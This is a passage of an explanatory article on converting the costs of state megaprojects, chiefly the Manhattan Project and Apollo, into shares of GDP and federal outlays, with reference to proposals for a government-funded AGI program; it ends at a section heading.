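# State megaprojects as shares of GDP and federal budgets, and what they imply for a public AGI program

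## How is a project's cost turned into a share of the economy or the budget?

A state megaproject is a very large undertaking that a government pays for and steers toward one goal, such as a weapon, a road network or a landing on the Moon. The dollar costs of these projects are hard to compare because the projects are decades apart, and a dollar bought far more in 1944 than it does now. Historians and budget analysts therefore tend to divide a project's cost by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, or by federal outlays, the money the US government pays out in a fiscal year. In the debate over artificial intelligence, people also cite these ratios to guess what a government might spend on a public AGI program. Such a program would be paid for and directed by a government to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most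 of the intellectual work people do.

The best-known official call for such a program is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, unanimously approved the report's 32 recommendations in November 2024. The first urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. The commissioners defined AGI more strictly than most people do, as systems that at least equal humans in every cognitive domain and outperform the sharpest human minds at every task. They also asked Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding for AI, cloud and data center companies, and to have the secretary of defense put AI supplies in the top priority class for defense orders. The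 commissioners did not say how much any of this would cost.

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis, defines such a project partly by its investment in computing, which would reach a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. It puts those shares at 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 percent for the whole of NASA in the Apollo years, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the 2025 economy. Whether those percentages are the right ones depends on which costs were counted, in which year, and against which total.

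Six projects give a wide spread of sizes and durations to compare:

- The Manhattan Project was the US Army's program to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War.
- Apollo was the NASA program that landed astronauts on the Moon between 1969 and 1972.
- The interstate highways are the national motorway network that the federal government and the states began building together in 1956.
- The Human Genome Project was an international effort, from 1990 to 2003, to read the sequence of human DNA.
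- ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that Europe, the United States, China and four other partners are building in southern France.
- The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is the 27-kilometer particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN runs near Geneva.

### Four ways to state one cost

Then-year dollars are amounts in the prices of the year in which the government spent them. Ledgers record spending in then-year dollars, so every other measure starts from them. They show how much money a project took at the time, but they are nearly useless for comparing spending in 1944 with spending in 1966, let alone 2026.

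Constant dollars are amounts adjusted for inflation to the prices of one chosen year. They show what the same labor, metal and engineering would cost at that year's prices, and the result depends on the price index used. Casey Dreier, the chief of space policy at the Planetary Society, a space exploration advocacy group, argues that the Consumer Price Index is a poor guide to the cost of a Moon program because it tracks what households buy. In *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (2019), he used an index that NASA keeps for aerospace projects, but still advised readers to treat any inflation adjustment as a guideline.

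Calculating a project's share of GDP requires no price index, because the project's spending and the economy's output are both measured in the same year's dollars, so inflation cancels out. The share is the fraction of the nation's production that went to the project, and it is about the best single measure of the sacrifice involved. The same rocket is a smaller sacrifice for a rich country than for a poor one, a difference that shows up in shares of GDP but not in constant dollars.

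A share of federal outlays is a more political measure, because it shows how much of the government's spending went to the project. A member of an appropriations committee has to find the money by taxing, borrowing or cutting something else, and so has reason to care more about this ratio than about the share of GDP. The two can move in opposite directions, as the figures for 1944 and 1966 will show.

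### Permission, promise and payment

The first step in calculating a project's share is to identify which kind of "spending" the numerator measures. An agency requests money; Congress grants budget authority, which is permission to commit it; the agency enters into obligations, mostly by signing contracts; and the Treasury eventually makes the payments, which are called outlays. The White House's *Introduction to the Historical Tables* (2026), the guide to the Office of Management and Budget's long-run budget statistics, warns that budget authority is not strictly additive across programs or, in many cases, from year to year. For interest on the debt, authority and outlays can be identical, but for a big construction program or weapons contract, Congress may grant a large sum at once that the agency spends over many years. Some authority for salaries lapses if the agency has not committed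 it by the end of the year, and some standby borrowing authority is never expected to be used.

A project's peak share depends on whether its cost is measured by budget authority, obligations or outlays. Suppose Congress grants $10 billion in one year for a plant. The agency signs $6 billion of contracts that year and $4 billion the next, and the Treasury pays $1 billion, $3 billion, $3 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion over five years. Each measure totals $10 billion, but the highest year is $10 billion by authority, $6 billion by obligations and $3 billion by outlays. As a share of GDP, the peak by authority is more than three times the peak by outlays.

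The Commission's proposal would raise this problem because multiyear contracting authority lets an agency commit money in one year that the Treasury will pay out over several. The headline figure in the year of the vote could therefore be far more than the program would spend that year. A fair comparison with Apollo or the Manhattan Project would use outlays for both programs, or at least obligations for both.

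### The costliest year and the whole bill

The peak-year share is a project's spending in its costliest year, divided by that year's GDP or federal outlays. It measures how hard the project pressed on the economy or the budget at its worst moment. The cumulative share measures the whole bill. It is the sum over all years of spending divided by that year's GDP, given as a percentage of one year's GDP:

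cumulative share = (spending in year 1 ÷ GDP in year 1) + (spending in year 2 ÷ GDP in year 2) + … and so on to the last year.

Each year's spending is divided by that year's GDP because dividing a project's total cost by a single year's GDP can be badly misleading. Apollo's total of $25.8 billion equals about 4.8 percent of US GDP in 1960, when the program's first costs appear, and about 1.8 percent of GDP in 1973, when the last ones do. Neither percentage is the share of GDP spent on Apollo in any year. Most of the money was spent between those two years, while the economy was growing.

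A cumulative share also doesn't show how the spending is spread over time. A total of 3 percent of a year's GDP could be spent in a single year, which would be a wartime effort, or at 0.2 percent a year for fifteen years, which a legislature might hardly notice. Judging what a government can sustain requires the peak, the total and the number of years. Comparing one project's peak with another's total is an error, but an easy one to make when both are labeled "percent of GDP".

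### Apollo, step by step

Dreier rebuilt Apollo's accounts from the budget documents that NASA sent to Congress for fiscal years 1961 to 1974. Each document lists what the agency had obligated two years earlier, so the yearly amounts are obligations, not outlays. Spacecraft, launch vehicles, development and operations came to $20.6 billion. Ground facilities, the tracking network, civil servants' salaries and other overhead added $5.2 billion. The total is $25.8 billion in then-year dollars, within 1.6 percent of the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in 1973. Including the Gemini flights and the robotic probes that prepared for Apollo raises the total to $28.0 billion, so an analyst has to decide what counts as "Apollo" before converting its cost to a share of GDP or the budget.

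The conversion to constant dollars works best with yearly data, since prices rose at different rates in the early 1960s and the early 1970s. Dreier's *Project Apollo 1960–1973*, the spreadsheet behind the reconstruction, applies NASA's index to each year's spending separately, with a wage index for construction. The total becomes $298.2 billion in 2024 dollars, or 11.6 times the original sum. Dreier has since updated it to $309 billion in 2025 dollars. (A caption under the newer table still refers to 2020 dollars, but the rise of under 4 percent from the 2024 figure looks like one more year of inflation, so the column heading is the label to trust.)

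In a third column, the spreadsheet scales Apollo by its share of GDP and gets $655.1 billion. A note beneath the table defines this figure as the spending that would have taken the same share of the economy in 2020. The $298 billion figure is for a different year, though the two are often quoted together as if they were for the same one. GDP data support the note. The column multiplies Apollo's cost by about 25, which is close to the growth in US GDP from a little over $0.8 trillion in 1966, near the middle of the program, to about $21.3 trillion in 2020, or 26 times as much. GDP in 2024 was about $29 trillion, some 36 times the 1966 level, which is too high to match the column.

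The smaller rows of the same column also fit a year-by-year calculation. The robotic probes, whose costs came early in the decade, when the economy was smaller, have a multiplier of 29. Development and operations came later and have a multiplier of 22.

Dividing $655.1 billion by 2020 GDP gives Apollo's cumulative share, about 3.1 percent of one year's GDP. That averages 0.22 percent a year over fourteen fiscal years, though the peak year was much higher. The same 3.1 percent of the 2024 economy is roughly $900 billion. Apollo's cost is therefore best presented as three figures together: $25.8 billion as NASA committed it, $298 billion at 2024 prices, and about $900 billion as an equal share of the 2024 economy.

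The last two differ because the American economy has grown much faster than aerospace prices have risen, so repeating Apollo's purchases would now take about a third of the share of output that it took then. For the same reason, it is a mistake to divide the inflation-adjusted cost by today's GDP to find Apollo's share in the 1960s. The result, about 1 percent, is the share Apollo would take if the country bought it again now.

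The $900 billion figure is more relevant to AGI than the $298 billion one. It reflects the share of output a country once gave to a single technical goal, which could carry over to an AGI program. The $298 billion is the price of a particular set of rockets, capsules and launch pads, which an AI program would not need. Neither is an estimate of what AGI would cost.

### From the economy to the budget

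The two ratios, share of GDP and share of federal outlays, are linked by a simple identity:

share of outlays = share of GDP ÷ (outlays ÷ GDP)

Dividing a project's share of GDP by the federal budget's share of GDP gives the project's share of the budget, because GDP cancels. Multiplying the project's share of the budget by the budget's share of GDP gives the project's share of GDP. Both calculations must use the same figure for project spending and the same figure for GDP.

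That relative size has changed greatly. Federal outlays were 3.4 percent of GDP at the start of the 1930s, according to the *Introduction to the Historical Tables* that accompanied the 2025 budget, and war spending drove them to a peak of 42.7 percent in 1944. For later years, the Congressional Research Service's *President's FY2027 Budget Request in Historical Context* (2026) gives the budget office's data in three parts: mandatory spending, such as Social Security and Medicare, which continues under existing law without a yearly vote; discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year in appropriations; and net interest. Together they came to 17.2 percent of GDP in 1966 and 23.1 percent in 2025. The table applies the identity to a project that takes exactly 1 percent of GDP.

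| Fiscal year | Federal outlays, % of GDP | 1% of GDP as % of all outlays | Discretionary outlays, % of GDP | 1% of GDP as % of discretionary outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 42.7 | 2.3 | – | – |
| 1966 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| 2025 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 16.2 |

(The discretionary series begins only in 1962.)

Berg and Ho put the atomic bomb project at 0.4 percent of GDP. That share of GDP would equal 0.9 percent of federal outlays in 1944, 2.3 percent in 1966, and 1.7 percent in 2025. A wartime project could take a noticeable share of the economy and still be a minor item in the budget, because the government was already spending more than 40 percent of GDP.

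A project costing a given share of GDP would take up a smaller share of total federal outlays today than in 1966, the year of Apollo's heaviest spending. But it would take up a larger share of discretionary spending, the part Congress appropriates each year, as the last column of the table shows. One percent of GDP equaled about a twelfth of discretionary spending in 1966 and about a sixth in 2025. Over that period, discretionary programs fell from two thirds of the budget to little more than a quarter, because mandatory spending grew from 4.5 to 13.7 percent of GDP and net interest from 1.2 to 3.2 percent. If an AGI program had to compete for yearly appropriations, as NASA did, the share of discretionary spending is the more relevant comparison, and it makes Apollo look harder to repeat than the share of total outlays suggests.

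Separate numbers support the figure for 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) reports Treasury totals for fiscal 2025 of $7.01 trillion in outlays and a $1.78 trillion deficit. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) put that deficit at 5.9 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $30.2 trillion and outlays of about 23 percent of GDP. Outlays rose to $7.40 trillion in fiscal 2026. In the spring before that fiscal year ended, the administration estimated its outlays at 23.5 percent of GDP, so the newest figures hardly change the conversion.

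Publications give different ratios for the same year, usually because they divide by different GDP figures. The budget office uses the GDP of the fiscal year. Until 1976 that year ran from July to June, so fiscal 1944 covers the second half of 1943 and the first half of 1944. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Federal Net Outlays as Percent of Gross Domestic Product* divides the same outlays by the GDP of the calendar year, which is usually larger in a growing economy, and gets 40.7 percent for 1944 and 16.5 percent for 1966. The Commerce Department also revises its GDP estimates, most recently for 2020 through 2024. In the years that matter here, these differences change a project's share by about a twentieth at most. When two published shares differ by half or more, the cause must be a different definition of the project's spending or a different choice of year.

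The identity can also be used in reverse to check loose claims. A claim that a program took 4 percent of the federal budget in 1966 implies that it took about 0.7 percent of GDP. In 1944, the same budget share would have meant 1.7 percent of GDP.

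## What share did the Manhattan Project take?

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of US GDP and about 1 percent of federal outlays. Its total cost was about 1 percent of one year's GDP. Recalculating these figures from the Army's monthly accounts, which survive in print, settles a disagreement over which year was the peak.

People quote both $1.9 billion and $2.2 billion as the project's total spending, and both are right because they run to different dates. The Manhattan Engineer District, the branch of the Army Corps of Engineers that ran the project, had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945 and $2.19 billion by the end of 1946, when it handed its plants to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The figures come from an appendix to *The New World*, the agency's official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. Stan Norris, a biographer of the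 project's director, General Leslie Groves, copied the appendix's monthly table into a comment on Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013).

Monthly spending adds up to $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945, the month of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings. The District spent another $440 million, a fifth of the final total, over the next sixteen months. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which reproduces an Energy Department history, puts spending at about $2.2 billion "by the end of the war", which is a quarter too high.

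Research before the Army took over added little to the total. The US government spent about $15 million on nuclear fission between 1939 and 1941, according to an overview of the project by Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons. The monthly table lists the earlier civilian work as a single $15 million entry in August 1942.

These are records of money spent, so they are close to outlays. There is no matching series for budget authority because Congress never voted a sum for the bomb by name. The money came from appropriations for the Corps of Engineers and for "Expediting Production", as Under Secretary of War Patterson explained in February 1945 (Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). Few members of Congress knew what it was for. Patterson had just told a House subcommittee that the project had spent $1.2 billion. The monthly accounts passed that amount in November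 1944, so his figure was rounded down or slightly out of date.

### An industry more than a laboratory

The Manhattan District's accounts to the end of 1945 divide the money by site, and also into "plant" and "operations". *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives both breakdowns.

| Site or item | Spending to end of 1945, $ million | % of total | Plant as % of the item |
|---|---|---|---|
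| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1,188 | 63 | 74 |
| – K-25 gaseous diffusion plant | 512 | 27 | 89 |
| – Y-12 electromagnetic plant | 478 | 25 | 63 |
| – Everything else at Oak Ridge | 199 | 11 | 62 |
| Hanford, Washington | 390 | 21 | 87 |
| Uranium, graphite and other materials | 103 | 5 | 20 |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | 74 | 4 | 50 |
| Research and development | 70 | 4 | 91 |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2 | 61 |
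| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1 | 59 |
| Total | 1,890 | 100 | 73 |

Oak Ridge and Hanford made the explosive material. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and the Oak Ridge plants separated it from the rest. Hanford's reactors turned uranium into plutonium, the other possible fuel. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs and the part of the project most people picture, took 4 percent of the money. Los Alamos and the research line together took less than 8 percent. Adding Clinton Laboratories, the experimental reactor site at Oak Ridge, brings the research share to 9 percent.

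Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research, and the accounts support this. They put 73 percent of spending under plant, but Hewlett and Anderson did not define the term. Wellerstein's best guess is that it covers construction and other one-off costs. It can't mean only factories, because 91 percent of the research line is also classed as plant. Even without the research line, plant makes up 70 percent of all spending. The 0.4 percent of GDP that America spent on the bomb therefore went mostly to building and running factories, not to atomic research.

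The factories cost so much partly because nobody knew which would work. *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memo from Groves to the secretary of war (Groves 1945), describes the December 1942 decision to build three major plants at once: the electromagnetic and gaseous diffusion plants at Oak Ridge and the plutonium works at Hanford. The planners expected at least one method to run into difficulties that would force them to abandon it. All three worked, and none proved so much better that Groves could safely drop the others. The project also paid for heavy water plants in case graphite failed in the reactors, and later for a small plant using a third method of separating uranium.

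The duplication proved useful because operators ended up running the uranium through the three Oak Ridge plants in sequence, raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.72 percent to 0.86, then to 23 and finally to an average of 84. But the spending reflects a decision, made under wartime pressure, to pay for several routes to a bomb at once, and a slower program could have tried them one by one.

The share of GDP that people now quote as a national commitment was never a target, and nobody planned to spend that much. An early estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million, but the Manhattan District spent $1.3 billion in those years. By late 1942 the president's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, were recommending an all-out effort at $400 million, less than a quarter of what the project had cost by the end of 1945.

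### Which year was the peak?

The standard figures, 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal outlays, come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). A note under its table gives 1946 as the project's peak year. The Brookings Institution, which published a study of the cost of US nuclear weapons in 1998, gives 1944. Both sources relied on Hewlett and Anderson.

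The monthly accounts support Brookings. The District spent $345 million in 1943, $939 million in 1944, $610 million in 1945 and $281 million in 1946, less than a third of the 1944 total. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944.

The Research Service's percentages are nevertheless correct for 1944. The budget tables it used, in the Office of Management and Budget's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2009, Historical Tables*, list GDP as $209.2 billion in fiscal 1944 and outlays as 43.6 percent of that, or about $91 billion. Dividing the $939 million spent in 1944 by those two amounts gives 0.449 percent of GDP and 1.03 percent of outlays, which round to the published 0.4 and 1.0. The same calculation for 1946 gives 0.5 percent of outlays and 0.13 percent of GDP, less than a third of the 1944 share, so the 1946 in the note looks like a slip.

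A smaller problem is that the $939 million covers calendar 1944, while the GDP and outlays cover fiscal 1944, which began six months earlier. Regrouping the monthly figures by fiscal year removes the mismatch.

| Fiscal year (July to June) | Project spending, $ million | GDP, $ billion | % of GDP | % of federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 77 | 180.3 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1944 | 730 | 209.2 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
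| 1945 | 857 | 221.4 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 1946 | 356 | 222.7 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 1947 (to December 1946) | 171 | 233.2 | 0.07 | – |
| Total | 2,191 | – | 1.01 | – |

On this basis, the project peaked in fiscal 1945, a year that neither study named, at 0.39 percent of GDP and 0.92 percent of outlays. With calendar years throughout, the peak is 0.42 percent of GDP in 1944, based on the GDP of about $224 billion implied by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis series. No other twelve-month period exceeded calendar 1944's spending by more than 1 percent. A fair estimate of the peak is therefore 0.4 percent of GDP and 0.9 to 1.0 percent of outlays.

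A full year of spending at the August 1944 rate would have taken about 0.6 percent of GDP, although that month's total may only reflect when large bills came due.

The two ratios also fell at different speeds after the peak. Between fiscal 1945 and fiscal 1946, the project's spending dropped by 58 percent, and its share of GDP fell by almost exactly as much. Its share of federal outlays fell by only 30 percent, because demobilization was shrinking the rest of the budget too. The budget share therefore understates the project's decline.

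### The whole bill

The Manhattan Project's cumulative share was about 1 percent of one year's GDP (1.01 percent, or 0.99 percent using calendar years). Counting spending only through the end of August 1945 lowers it to about 0.8 percent, which is the better figure for the cost of the wartime bombs.

The Manhattan Project's total cost of $2.19 billion equals 1.05 percent of GDP in fiscal 1944 and 0.98 percent in fiscal 1946. Dividing the total by a single year's GDP is much less misleading here than for Apollo, because the project was short and nominal GDP grew little between those years.

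The District spent nearly three quarters of the money in two of the five fiscal years. Spread evenly, the 1 percent total would have been 0.2 percent a year.

Converting the cost to constant dollars gives much less stable results. Brookings converted $1.89 billion to $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. The Congressional Research Service converted the larger total, $2.2 billion, to about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, which is hardly more even though prices had risen for another twelve years. Wellerstein used an index of production workers' pay and got $30 billion in 2012 dollars for the smaller total. Each index is defensible, so a headline writer can choose among these figures.

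### Beside the rest of the war

The United States spent more than 40 percent of GDP on national defense in both 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020), so the Manhattan Project took only about 1 percent of defense spending even in its costliest year. The $1.89 billion spent on the project through the end of 1945 was between 0.6 and 0.7 percent of the war's total cost to the country, which is estimated at $288 billion to $300 billion.

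Brookings also compared the bomb's cost with spending on ordinary weapons, in 1996 dollars. The project had cost $20 billion by August 1945, less than a third of what the Army spent on tanks ($64 billion) and about two thirds of what it spent on conventional bombs, mines and grenades ($31.5 billion). That was not far below spending on small arms, excluding ammunition ($24 billion).

The most expensive weapons project of the war was the B-29, the long-range bomber that dropped the atomic bomb. Wellerstein estimates that its research and production cost about $3 billion, roughly one and a half times the cost of the bomb. A rougher calculation, multiplying 3,970 aircraft by about $640,000 each, gives $2.5 billion before development costs, which is still more than the bomb cost. People arguing about what a government can spend on a single technology rarely mention the B-29, perhaps because it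 was one aircraft among many.

The Manhattan Project's low share of GDP understates how heavily it drew on a few scarce inputs. It employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, about 0.2 percent of the labor force. But in 1943, by one estimate Wellerstein cites, it was using more than half of the Army's construction labor and steel, and Oak Ridge alone used about 1 percent of the country's electricity.

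The usual total leaves out some of the cost of delivering the bombs. The Army Air Forces' Silverplate program modified 46 B-29s to carry atomic weapons, trained their crews and supported them on Tinian, the Pacific island from which they flew. Brookings excludes the program's cost, $76 million in 1996 dollars, from the project's total. At the rate Brookings used to convert the project's other costs, that is only about $7 million in wartime dollars, so adding $76 million directly to the $1.89 billion would overstate the omission more than tenfold.

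The Silverplate figure probably excludes the cost of the aircraft, which would have been about $29 million more at the average price. Adding both the Silverplate figure and the aircraft would raise the wartime total by about 2 percent, leaving the peak share at 0.4 percent. The total also excludes Britain's contributions, including its half of a $25 million fund for buying uranium abroad. Counting the entire B-29 program would more than double the total, but the Air Forces bought nearly 4,000 B-29s and adapted about one in ninety for atomic weapons.

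## What share did Apollo take, and why do published figures differ by a factor of two?

At its peak in the mid-1960s, Apollo took between 0.4 and 0.5 percent of US GDP, and NASA as a whole took a little under 0.8 percent. Writers use both figures for the cost of going to the Moon, so Apollo's share can appear equal to the Manhattan Project's in one article and twice as large in another.

The Congressional Research Service gave the lower figure in a 2009 comparison, which put Apollo alone at $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, or 0.4 percent of GDP and 2.2 percent of federal outlays. Berg and Ho's figure of 0.8 percent of GDP covers all of NASA. They label it that way, but people who repeat the number often leave that out.

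Recalculating confirms both figures. In fiscal 1966, GDP was $780.5 billion and federal outlays were $134.5 billion (White House 2020). *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the lunar spacecraft, gives the unrounded Apollo amount as $2,967 million, which is 0.38 percent of GDP and 2.2 percent of federal outlays. The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* gives NASA's total outlays that year as $5,933 million, almost exactly twice the Apollo amount, which is 0.76 percent of GDP and 4.4 percent of federal outlays.

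### What lies between the two figures

Spending on NASA's other programs explains only about half of the difference between the two figures. We can reconcile them step by step using the yearly accounts that Dreier rebuilt.

| Costs included, fiscal 1966 | $ million | % of GDP | % of federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo spacecraft, rockets and operations | 2,941 | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| Plus Apollo's facilities, tracking and overhead | 3,334 | 0.43 | 2.5 |
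| Plus Gemini and the robotic Moon probes | 3,805 | 0.49 | 2.8 |
| Plus the rest of NASA | 5,351 | 0.69 | 4.0 |
| All of NASA, by outlays instead of obligations | 5,933 | 0.76 | 4.4 |

The rest of NASA, including its science, satellite and aeronautics work, makes up 52 percent of the gap between the top and bottom rows. Another 29 percent is money that NASA committed to the lunar effort but did not book under Apollo's research and development line. The remaining 19 percent comes from timing, because the first four rows are obligations, and in 1966 NASA paid out $582 million more than it newly committed as bills for earlier contracts came due.

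In the historical data book on its first decade, NASA (2023) prefers obligations as the measure of activity because payments often lag the work by several years. Outlays are still the better match for shares of the federal budget.

Neither common figure is the best one for Apollo. The lower one leaves out the launch sites, tracking network and civil servants that the Moon landings required. The Manhattan Project's accounts include plant and government overhead, so the often-quoted equal shares of 0.4 percent compare nearly complete costs for that project with partial costs for Apollo. The higher Apollo figure includes research that NASA would have done anyway.

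### The $4.5 billion that was not NASA's total

The Congressional Research Service also gives NASA's total funding in fiscal 1966 as $4.5 billion, which is too low by any measure in NASA's own records. NASA lists $5,175 million in appropriations, $5,351 million in obligations and $5,933 million in expenditures. Its expenditure figures are within $2 million of the White House's outlay series in every year from 1962 to 1968.

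At the time, Congress funded NASA through three accounts: research and development, administrative operations, and construction of facilities. The 1966 appropriation for research and development alone was $4,531 million, close to the figure the Service gives as the total. Administrative operations, which included salaries, received another $584 million, and construction received $60 million.

The mistake can be traced to two published tables. *Chariots for Apollo* has a column headed "NASA Total" that lists $4,511.6 million for 1966, and a widely used table on NASA's history website has a similar column, which Dreier identified as covering only the research and development account. In *Chariots for Apollo*, the entries for 1960, 1961 and 1963 equal NASA's full appropriations, but those from 1964 onward are close to the research and development account alone. The column therefore shows NASA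 growing by 8 percent in fiscal 1964, when its appropriations rose by 39 percent.

The error does not affect the Service's 0.4 and 2.2 percent, which are Apollo's cost as shares of GDP and federal outlays and do not depend on the NASA total. But anyone who uses the $4.5 billion to calculate NASA's share will get 0.58 percent of GDP and 3.4 percent of outlays, which match neither Apollo's share nor NASA's. The $4.5 billion figure also makes Apollo's direct costs look like 66 percent of the agency's funding in 1966, when they were 55 percent of its obligations.

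Some published budget shares are higher because they use a smaller denominator. The introduction to the data book puts NASA's first ten years at a little over 3 percent of federal spending, but dividing the same obligations by today's series for total outlays gives only 2.7 percent. The difference is probably because the budgets presidents presented until the late 1960s left out trust funds such as Social Security's. Dividing by the outlays of federal funds alone, which the White House still lists separately, gives 3.3 percent. The same change in denominator raises NASA's 1966 share from 4.4 percent to 5.6 percent. NASA's share of discretionary spending that year was about 6.6 percent.

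### Why the totals run from $19.4 billion to $28 billion

NASA's own accountants could not settle what Apollo cost. In the agency's archive, Dreier found an undated agenda for an "Apollo Cost Consensus Meeting", with notes recording that the data were extremely sketchy and that estimates typically differed by 15 to 20 percent. The published totals differ by more than that, but adding three groups of costs to the lowest total reconciles them almost completely.

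- The lowest total, $19.4 billion, misses about $1.2 billion of direct costs, nearly all of it from before fiscal 1964. Adding that money gives $20.6 billion.
- Facilities, tracking and overhead cost $5.2 billion, which brings the total to $25.8 billion.
- Gemini cost $1.3 billion and the robotic probes $0.9 billion, which brings the total for the whole lunar effort to $28.0 billion.

The Congressional Research Service used the $19.4 billion total, although it knew that NASA had also published $25.4 billion. It suggested that some analysts were probably including Apollo's first studies, the Skylab space station and the 1975 joint flight with the Soviet Union. Dreier's accounts suggest a different explanation, because they reach $25.8 billion with no line for Skylab or the joint flight.

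Most of the missing direct costs were for rockets. NASA committed $1.36 billion to the Saturn launch vehicles and their engines in fiscal 1960 through 1963, according to Dreier. For the same four years, the table in *Chariots for Apollo* lists only $91 million for launch vehicles, all of it in 1963, although the first Saturn I flew in 1961. From 1965 on, the two sources' figures for Apollo's direct costs differ by no more than 1 percent in every year that both cover.

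The lower series also contains some money that NASA probably never spent. Its 1962 entries include $108 million for orbital flight tests, biomedical tests and high-speed reentry tests. Dreier traced such entries to NASA's 1962 budget request, prepared in early 1961, and thinks the Gemini program later absorbed the tests. The series therefore mixes money NASA requested with money it committed, under the heading of appropriations.

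Dreier had to rearrange NASA's budget entries to follow the same item from year to year, because NASA kept changing its categories. In the early 1960s it grouped the development of the Saturn engines with their purchase. Later it charged purchased engines to each rocket and listed development separately. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* takes its figures for facilities and overhead from two internal NASA reports, one from February 1973 and the other undated but probably from 1969. The $5.2 billion for facilities and overhead is therefore less certain than the direct costs, which NASA reported to Congress every year.

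Dreier describes the reconstruction as a generous reading. It counts work on the Saturn rockets from before Apollo formally began, because NASA used them mainly to reach the Moon. This raises the launch vehicle total from the $9.1 billion NASA reported to $9.4 billion, which explains most of the difference between the reconstruction's total of $25.8 billion and the official $25.4 billion. The official figure was roughly right, but it was of little use for calculating shares because NASA did not break it down by year.

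Whether to include Gemini and the robotic probes, which brings the total to $28 billion, is a matter of judgment. Gemini taught astronauts to rendezvous and work in orbit, and the probes photographed landing sites and tested whether the lunar surface would bear a spacecraft's weight. NASA needed both the experience and the data before it could land anyone. The case for including Gemini is therefore stronger than the case for counting the B-29 as part of the Manhattan Project, since the Air Forces would have wanted the bomber even without an atomic bomb. Including Gemini and the probes adds $2.2 billion, less than a tenth of Apollo's total. Leaving out facilities and overhead changes the total by more than twice that amount.

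The accounts also show that Apollo spent its money differently from the Manhattan Project. Rockets took 36 percent of the $25.8 billion, including about a quarter of the total for the Saturn V, and spacecraft took 32 percent. Construction took 7 percent, whereas plant made up nearly three quarters of the Manhattan Project's spending. NASA's staffing figures imply that about 410,000 people were working across all its programs in mid-1965, roughly nine in ten of them for contractors. That was more than three times the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

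### From 1961 to 1973

The table below uses obligations for Apollo, taken from Dreier, and outlays for NASA. The Apollo figures include facilities and overhead but not Gemini or the probes. Because obligations are recorded before the money is spent, the Apollo columns may be somewhat ahead of actual spending.

| Fiscal year | Apollo, $ billion | Apollo, % of GDP | Apollo, % of outlays | NASA, $ billion | NASA, % of GDP | NASA, % of outlays |
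|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.8 |
| 1962 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 1.26 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 1963 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 1.8 | 2.55 | 0.41 | 2.3 |
| 1964 | 3.17 | 0.48 | 2.7 | 4.17 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| 1965 | 3.20 | 0.45 | 2.7 | 5.09 | 0.72 | 4.3 |
| 1966 | 3.33 | 0.43 | 2.5 | 5.93 | 0.76 | 4.4 |
| 1967 | 3.38 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 5.43 | 0.65 | 3.4 |
| 1968 | 3.01 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 4.72 | 0.53 | 2.7 |
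| 1969 | 2.45 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 4.25 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 1970 | 1.93 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 3.75 | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| 1971 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 3.38 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| 1972 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 3.42 | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| 1973 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.31 | 0.24 | 1.3 |

Apollo's funding grew about tenfold from 1961 to 1964. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, argues that this early surge let NASA take on many engineering problems at once.

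Apollo's share of GDP was highest in fiscal 1964, at 0.48 percent, when facilities and overhead are included. Most accounts date the peak to 1966, which is right for direct costs alone. Including facilities moves the peak earlier because NASA committed $638 million to them in 1964 and only $29 million in 1966, when most of the launch and test sites had already been funded. Apollo's obligations in dollars kept rising slightly until 1967, but the economy grew faster.

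NASA's funding peaked at nearly the same share of GDP whether measured by appropriations (0.77 percent in fiscal 1964), obligations (0.78 percent in 1965) or outlays (0.76 percent in 1966). The peaks are so close because Congress voted NASA's money year by year, and the agency committed and spent it fairly quickly. Payments for Apollo therefore probably reached about the same peak as commitments, perhaps a year or so later, which is some reassurance about the Apollo columns.

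### How long it lasted, and the whole bill

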